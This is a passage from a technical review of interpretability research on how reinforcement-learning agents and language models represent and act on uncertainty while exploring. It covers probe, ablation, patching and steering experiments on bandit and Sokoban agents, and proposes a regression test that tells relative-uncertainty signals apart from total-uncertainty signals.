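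Neither Llama study reports how well a linear probe estimates prediction error or uncertainty from the same activations, so a correlation of 0.58 is hard to judge. If a probe reached 0.95 on new runs, most of the signal would lie outside the selected latent, so ablating that latent would remove only part of the signal. If the probe did no better than 0.58, the latent would contain nearly everything a linear method can find. The probe needs the same baselines as in a recurrent agent, such as trial number, use counts and raw history.

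Autoencoders are still useful when the researcher doesn't know which variable to look for. They also provide latents to ablate, but a researcher can ablate a probe's direction too, after converting the probe's weights into a pattern.

### Stating a strategy and acting on it

A language model can write down a good exploration strategy and then not follow it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each bandit arm's UCB value and act on those values. They ran 64 bandits for 50 steps each and counted the reasoning as correct if it identified the arm with the highest UCB value.

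The model's reasoning was correct about 90% of the time according to Schmied and colleagues' table of outcomes, or 87% according to their text. But the model chose the arm it had just identified in only 24% of those correct cases. In 64%, it made what they call a greedy choice, taking the arm with the highest UCB value among those it had already tried.

By this definition, a choice can count as greedy instead of optimal only if the best arm is still untried. The gap therefore mostly reflects the model's failure to try new arms. It also builds up over time, since an arm the model avoids stays untried and can produce the same mismatch on every later step. In bandits with ten arms, the 27B model tried only about 65% of them, and it stopped trying new ones after about ten steps.

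The models seem to struggle more with exploring than with using what they have learned. Their performance improved a great deal when Schmied and colleagues had them try every arm once at the start. Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* and found reasoning models most promising for exploitation, though often too slow or expensive to use.

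When one action appeared many times in the prompt, the smallest Gemma model, with 2B parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time. A latent that tracks how often each action was used could therefore drive repetition in one model, support exploration in another, or have no effect on choices.

The gap between reasoning and action can also make regression results misleading. Once Gemma has written the UCB values into its context, a decoder should easily recover them from the activations, because the numbers are already in the model's input, even though the model mostly doesn't use them to choose actions. To find an exploration signal that the model computes without writing it down, researchers have to record activations before the reasoning begins or use a model that answers directly.

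*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without such reasoning in two tasks from human research: Gershman's two-armed bandit, with the same variances as in the worked example, and a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs. Reasoning increased directed exploration in both tasks, but brought the models to human levels only in the two-armed bandit. The study used commercial models and analysed only their choices, so its results do not show whether reasoning creates an uncertainty signal or makes the model act on one it already has.

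Training may offer a way to find out. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on its own reasoning with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of arms it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus of 1 during training each time the model tried a new arm raised the share from about 50% to 70%. Because Gemma's weights are public, a researcher could fit the same decoder for relative uncertainty before and after this training. As in the comparison of agents trained with different rewards, both versions would be given identical histories, and neither would write out its reasoning.

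## Intervention experiments on the signals that regression finds

A regression can locate a candidate signal, but it can't show that the agent's choices depend on it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the choices change. The usual interventions are ablation, activation patching and steering, and it is often easier to produce a large effect with them than to interpret it.

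### What ablation, patching and steering test

Suppose a regression has linked relative uncertainty to a direction d, of length 1, in a layer with activations h. The strength of the signal at any moment is d·h. The interventions replace h with:

ablation: h − (d·h − m)d

patching: h + (d·h* − d·h)d

steering: h + cd

Ablation sets m to either zero or the average of d·h over many trials. This stops the signal from varying, which tests whether behaviour depends on that variation. The average is usually safer because the signal may never be close to zero in normal play.

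In patching, h* comes from a second run of the same network, which tests whether a difference between the two runs affects behaviour through d. The matched histories described earlier, in which the arms are exchanged, suit this test well. Both arms have the same estimated value, and relative uncertainty is 1.45 in one history and −1.45 in the other. With the average weight that Tomov and colleagues estimated for people (w₂ = 0.175), an agent would choose arm A with a probability of 0.60 after the first history and 0.40 after the second. If copying only the component along d from the second run into the first lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45, that component accounts for three quarters of the difference. Patching also transfers anything else that lies along d, such as a count of pulls.

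Steering adds a fixed amount c of the direction and tests whether this is enough to change behaviour. It reveals less about what the network normally does, because the researcher chooses c and can make it larger than any natural variation. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) steered trained policies with combinations of sparse autoencoder latents. It cautions that a useful combination does not show that any single latent represents one meaningful concept.

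The choice of the direction d also matters. In the two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal and n is the disturbance. Removing the activations' component along the decoder's weights, (1, −1), changes both channels to n + s/2, which leaves half the signal in channel 1 and adds half to channel 2. Subtracting the decoded signal along its pattern, (1, 0), changes both channels to n and removes the signal completely.

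### Why a signal can be decodable yet unused

Ablating a signal when the agent chooses an action has no effect if the policy doesn't use the signal. For example, a greedy agent might use uncertainty only to set its learning rate. Ablating the uncertainty signal during a choice would then change nothing, but ablating it while the agent processes a reward would change its later value estimates. Comparing ablations at different times can therefore show what the agent uses the signal for. An ablation may also have no effect because other units compensated.

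Reproducibility doesn't show that a feature affects task performance either. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a language model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations at once, to find features specific to one of them. The features reappeared across random seeds, but in 100 paired tests, ablating them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random ablation of the same size.

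### Why a drop in performance does not identify a signal

Setting a unit to zero could make performance collapse even if the unit carries no information, because many networks divide each layer's activations by their root mean square before the next computation. Suppose a layer has 3,584 units, one of which is always at 300 while the others have a typical size of 1. The root mean square is 5.1. Setting the large unit to zero reduces it to 1, so every other unit's input to the next computation grows about fivefold. Replacing the large unit with its average would change nothing, because the unit is constant.

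A better control does as much general damage as the ablation being tested. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* used such a control in studying grammar. The study identified a small set of neurons with unusual output distributions and removed only their negative inputs. This raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) and sharply reduced scores on grammar tests. Doing the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons, until perplexity had risen by the same amount, left grammar largely intact but did more harm on other benchmarks. General damage cannot easily explain this pattern, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation, because each ablation impaired an ability that the other largely spared.

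### Value and prediction-error units in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, reported one of the largest ablation effects in this literature. They studied language models solving problems, mostly in mathematics, where a correct final answer earns a reward of 1. The value of a partial answer is therefore the probability that the model will go on to solve the problem. They looked for "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", which are single units of the residual stream that predict value and prediction error, respectively.

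To find value units, they trained a small nonlinear probe on the activations of one layer. They used temporal-difference learning, which trains the probe's estimate at each token to match its estimate at the next, and its last estimate to match the reward. They then measured the probe's AUC on the activations just before the model began its answer. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a problem the model goes on to solve than to one it fails (0.5 is chance).

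Next they ranked the units by the total absolute weight connecting each one to the probe, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC hardly fell even when under 1% of the units remained. A small set of units is therefore enough to make the prediction, but the signal may not be concentrated in those units. Nearby units share much of their information, so a probe trained on a random 1% might do nearly as well.

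The probe predicted only modestly well, with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the probe on both benchmarks (0.77 against 0.71, and 0.65 against 0.63). Xu and colleagues also reported the probe's results at its best pruning level, which gives it a small advantage if they chose that level on the same data. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the model's written solution contains much of the evidence.

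For prediction errors, they divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from each break. The share of correct completions estimates the value V̂ at that point, and the prediction error is the change over one paragraph:

δₜ = γV̂(sₜ) − V̂(sₜ₋₁)

A second probe predicted δ from the paragraph's average activations, and again a small set of units did about as well as the whole layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation with δ, averaged over layers and seeds, was 0.28 for paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, it fell to 0.15.

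Leaving out small changes also makes it harder to tell a prediction error from the current value. If successive values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the current value and the change would be 0.71. Among changes larger than 0.3, it would be 0.89, because large rises have to end high and large falls low. Real values within one answer are related, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. A regression with the current and previous values as separate predictors would address it.

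When Xu and colleagues used the probe to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph break, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. So the activations contain information that can improve the answers, but the model itself may not use it.

### What happened when they removed the value units

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value units (about 36) to zero in each of four early layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. They compared this with zeroing the same number of units chosen in other ways. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, where the intact model scored 75.2%.

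| Layer | Value units | Random units | Units from a next-token probe | Units with the largest weights | Units chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

(Wanda is a pruning method that takes both the size of the weights and the size of the activations into account.)

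The effect is far too large to be chance, so these units clearly matter to the model, but the result doesn't show that they matter because they carry value. Xu and colleagues chose them by probe weight, which can pick out units that merely help the probe cancel noise. A weight's size also depends on the scale of the unit's activations, since halving the activations and doubling the weight leaves the probe's output unchanged. The units in the fourth column had the largest weights in a probe for next-token prediction, the task the model performs at every step, yet removing them did no harm. A large probe weight is evidently a poor guide to what the model needs.

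To test whether the effect was specific to reward, Xu and colleagues zeroed the value units in layer 2 and measured accuracy on other tasks.

| Benchmark | Task | Intact | Value units at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

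This rules out a complete breakdown of the model, at least in layer 2. But a solution to a mathematics problem is usually much longer than the name of a person or place, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. If the ablation caused a fatal mistake at one token in 1,000, a 700-token solution would avoid such mistakes about half the time, which roughly matches the drop on MATH500, while a five-token answer would avoid them 99.5% of the time. A fairer comparison would use tasks that need equally long answers but little reasoning, such as copying a long text with small changes.

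It is also unclear why losing a value signal should stop a model from doing mathematics. A model that could no longer estimate its chance of success might persist with a bad approach or express too much confidence, but it should still be able to solve an easy problem. Persistence and overconfidence would therefore be better things to measure than accuracy.

Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and say that the units "might be" related to reward, but they refer to causal evidence in their abstract and say in their conclusion that the experiments confirm a specific tie to reward. As possible confounds, they note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different units and that the selected units overlap with units that have very large activations.

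The second confound is more serious, because zeroing such units can disturb the whole layer, as in the rescaling example. Xu and colleagues partly tested this in layer 2. MATH500 accuracy was 76.0% after they zeroed "massive activations", which are extremely large values, and 65.8% after they zeroed "rogue dimensions", which are units that dominate measures of similarity between activations. Zeroing the value units lowered it much further, to 37.0%, so neither group alone explains the result. The controls don't cover layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%, and zeroing a combination of large units could do more harm than zeroing one group. The simplest checks would be to replace the value units with their averages instead of zero, and to repeat the ablation without the units that overlap.

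This doubt remains despite the overlap between models. The top 1% of value units in the base model and in a version trained by reinforcement learning had an intersection-over-union of 0.28, so about 44% of the units were the same, compared with about 1% by chance. But the units with very large activations may well stay the same during such training too.

To connect value units with prediction-error units, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value units in earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model and followed one prediction-error unit, number 1,517 in layer 5. Its peaks and troughs moved, whereas zeroing a random 20% changed little. One unit is not enough to establish a system, and an ablation that ruins the model's reasoning would probably disturb many later units. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

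### Steering with the entropy of choices

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, intervened directly on exploration. They had the language model Mixtral-8x7B play two-armed bandits in which the arms were described as buttons and the rewards had a standard deviation of 10. The model wrote a short thought before each choice. It usually settled on one button after a few trials, even when both buttons had an average reward of 100.

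At each step they sampled 25 completions and calculated the entropy of the resulting choices:

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

With two buttons, H is zero if the model always makes the same choice and reaches its maximum, 0.69, if it is equally likely to press either. They then took the activations zₜ at the last token of each prompt, subtracted their average over the run, weighted them by entropy, and added them up:

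u = (1/Z) Σ Hₜ(zₜ − z̄)

The sum covers all steps of all runs, and Z is the sum of the entropies. Subtracting a run's average entropy from each Hₜ would not change u, because the deviations from a run's average add up to zero. Each entry of u is therefore proportional to that unit's covariance with entropy within runs. This vector is a pattern in Haufe's sense, built without a decoder, so it avoids the problem with probe weights.

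On 100 test prompts, adding a multiple of u to the layer 16 activations while the model wrote its answer substantially raised the entropy of its choices. Adding a vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed the entropy up to the point where the model stopped naming valid buttons. A vector computed from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and the method worked in a second model, DBRX.

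These results show that changing the activations along a direction can make choices more variable. Rahn and colleagues further conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its decisions. This is reasonable if uncertainty means being undecided between two actions, which is close to what entropy measures. They did not measure the model's uncertainty about how much reward each button gives, which is a different variable.

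A rise in entropy can't separate directed from random exploration. Suppose an agent chooses arm A with probability 0.90. An uncertainty bonus for arm B could lower this to 0.70, and so could a general flattening of the choice curve. Either would raise entropy from 0.33 to 0.61. The two effects differ only if arm A is the uncertain one. The bonus would then raise the probability of choosing A to 0.98 and lower entropy to about 0.10, while flattening would again lower the probability to 0.70. Fitting the choice regression with and without steering would use this difference to tell the two apart.

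The steered model's written thoughts give some evidence that steering did more than add variability. Words such as "variance", "volatility" and "uncertainty" became more common, while words such as "superior" and "reinforces" were typical without steering. In one example, the steered model pressed the other button again because that button's results seemed variable. But variance and volatility describe the noise in single rewards, which is risk, not estimation uncertainty. The thoughts also may not control the choice. Rahn and colleagues found that late in an unsteered run, the model was committed to a button before it had written anything, and the thought that followed made no difference.

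Entropy also falls quickly over a run, so u contains whatever else changes with time, including the length of the history. Steering with u might therefore make the model behave as if the game had just begun. The shuffled vector doesn't test for this, because shuffling removes the trial-number component along with everything else. A second vector built from trial number alone would test for it, as would removing the part of the entropy that trial number predicts.

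### Other interventions on exploration

In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), exploration means leaving one cluster of related concepts for another. The study derived a direction from activations just before such switches and added it to the residual stream. The control was a random vector of the same length and strength, with any component along the switching direction removed. Steering changed the rate of switching, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the layer. Pushing towards switching worked more consistently than pushing against it. The task has no arms with uncertain payoffs, so the direction could reflect the end of a cluster as easily as a drive to explore.

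Li and colleagues designed a patching experiment for a recurrent agent that normally needs about 250 steps to find the goal in a maze. The experiment replaces the agent's initial hidden state with one from an agent that can already reach the goal directly, which should let it skip the search. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions most strongly related across two sets of data, identifies the leading shared dimensions of the state. To test which part of the state matters, the experiment randomises either these dimensions or all the others before the transfer. If the agent searches again only when the leading dimensions are randomised, they hold the information it needs to skip the search. That information is probably the goal's location, however, and an agent that has the location does not need to explore, so the experiment could end exploration without revealing the signal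 that drives it.

### From a probe to a predicted plan

The most complete evidence linking a signal found by regression to an agent's behaviour comes from a study of planning, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It analyses an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent has no built-in planning procedure. Its three recurrent layers preserve the layout of the board, with 32 activations per square in each layer, and the layers update three times before every move.

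Bush and colleagues first guessed that a planner would need two variables for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (four directions and "never"). They trained a linear probe with only 160 weights to predict these values from the activations at the same square. It did much better than probes given the raw board, even one that also received the neighbouring squares. So the agent had computed information about its own future moves that a linear probe cannot read from the board.

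Bush and colleagues then looked at how the decoded plans developed. In some games a route grew from a box towards a target, and in others it grew backwards from the target. Sometimes the agent dropped an obvious route that was blocked. When they made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

The intervention was tested on levels with a short and a long solution, where the intact agent takes the short one. It added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the required direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels of each type, for trained probes and for random vectors of similar length.

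| Layer | Longer walk, trained probe | Longer walk, random vector | Longer push, trained probe | Longer push, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because damage to the agent would rarely make it solve a puzzle by one particular inefficient route. Random vectors still succeeded in about a third of the levels in several conditions, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success varied greatly between vectors, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the longer walk. The clearest result is for the longer push in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

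Bush and colleagues steered with probe weights, which don't necessarily match how the agent represents the plan. Their success suggests that the weights and the agent's activation patterns were similar enough here for steering to work, although steering with the patterns might have worked better in the cases that failed.

Among versions of the agent saved after every million steps of early training, those whose plans were easier to decode benefited more from extra computation time. This is weaker evidence than the steering result, because decodability and the benefit from extra time both rise during training and would correlate even if neither depended on the other.

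A comparable study of exploration would decode relative uncertainty better than a baseline given the raw history, then increase the uncertainty signal for one arm and predict on which trials the agent will switch to that arm. The agent should otherwise keep playing well. Planning variables are easier to test this way because they describe the agent's own future moves and are therefore closely tied to its actions, while uncertainty enters the decision earlier and competes with value.

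### A test that separates the two uncertainty signals

The choice regression leads to a more specific test. No published study appears to have run it on an artificial agent, so what follows is a proposal. The regression is

P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

If an intervention holds the agent's relative-uncertainty signal at zero, the second term disappears from its decisions. A regression on its choices that still uses the true relative uncertainty should then give w₂ = 0 and leave w₃ unchanged. If the intervention instead holds the total-uncertainty signal at a constant T, the third term becomes w₃V/T, a multiple of V. A regression that still uses the true total uncertainty should then give w₃ = 0, leave w₂ unchanged, and raise w₁ by the original w₃ divided by T.

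The table shows the predictions for an agent with w₁ = 0.10, w₂ = 0.10 and w₃ = 0.50, and an average total uncertainty of 5.

| Intervention | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Relative-uncertainty signal held at 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total-uncertainty signal held at 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Value-difference signal held at 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Unrelated noise (standard deviation 1) added to the decision | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

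The last row shows why a fall in w₂ is, by itself, weak evidence of a specific effect. Noise shrinks all three weights by the same factor, here 1/√2, because the regression measures them relative to the noise in choices. A specific effect has to change the ratio between the weights. The rise in w₁ also points to a specific effect, because general damage would lower w₁. It also distinguishes the loss of total uncertainty from the loss of value, since both remove w₃.

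The intact agent must have clearly positive values of both w₂ and w₃, or one of the ablations would have nothing to remove. A researcher could train agents on many kinds of bandit and select the agents that show both. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson found half of the pattern in people, using magnetic stimulation to reduce directed exploration without reducing random exploration. The other half would need an intervention that reduces random exploration and spares directed exploration.

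Finding separate directions for relative and total uncertainty may be difficult, because both depend on the same standard deviations. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses one comparison for uncertainty and another for incorrect answers to sort sparse autoencoder latents into those that respond to only one and those that respond to both. As a first step, the same could be done for relative and total uncertainty by using trials on which one varies and the other doesn't. A latent that responds significantly to only one of them may still respond weakly to the other, as with the simulated policy neurons that were mistaken for action-value neurons, so the size of both effects matters.

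A network might also store σ(A) and σ(B) themselves and combine them only at the last step. Removing their difference would then leave the agent with the average of the two for both arms. In the worked example, with standard deviations of 3.02 and 10, the average is 6.51 and total uncertainty changes only from 10.44 to 9.21, so w₃ should mostly survive. Removing their sum works less well. If s is the constant average that replaces it, total uncertainty becomes

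√(2s² + RU²/2)

which still varies with relative uncertainty. In such an agent the second ablation would leave part of w₃ in place, and the researcher would have to hold total uncertainty constant where the network computes it.

Uncertainty also sets the learning rate, so an ablation that lasts for a whole bandit would change the agent's value estimates and make the researcher's V wrong. It is better to replay recorded histories to the intact agent, intervene only at the step where it chooses, and discard the altered state afterwards, so that the intact and altered agents face identical histories. Many agents also output the probability of each action, so the researcher can regress Φ⁻¹(P(A)) on the three terms without sampling thousands of choices.

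The predicted effects of steering are different. Adding a constant c to the relative-uncertainty signal adds w₂c to the decision variable on every trial. This changes the intercept but not w₂, so measuring only w₂ would miss the effect. Raising the total-uncertainty signal should flatten the choice curve.

As controls, the researcher should repeat the procedure with random directions of equal strength, and with a direction unrelated to uncertainty whose removal lowers the agent's reward by the same amount. These controls matter most for language models, where an ablation can stop the model from making any valid choices, as it did when Pan and colleagues removed the uncertainty latent from their larger model. Intervening at the final choice, in a model that still names valid arms, would at least leave enough data to estimate the regression weights.
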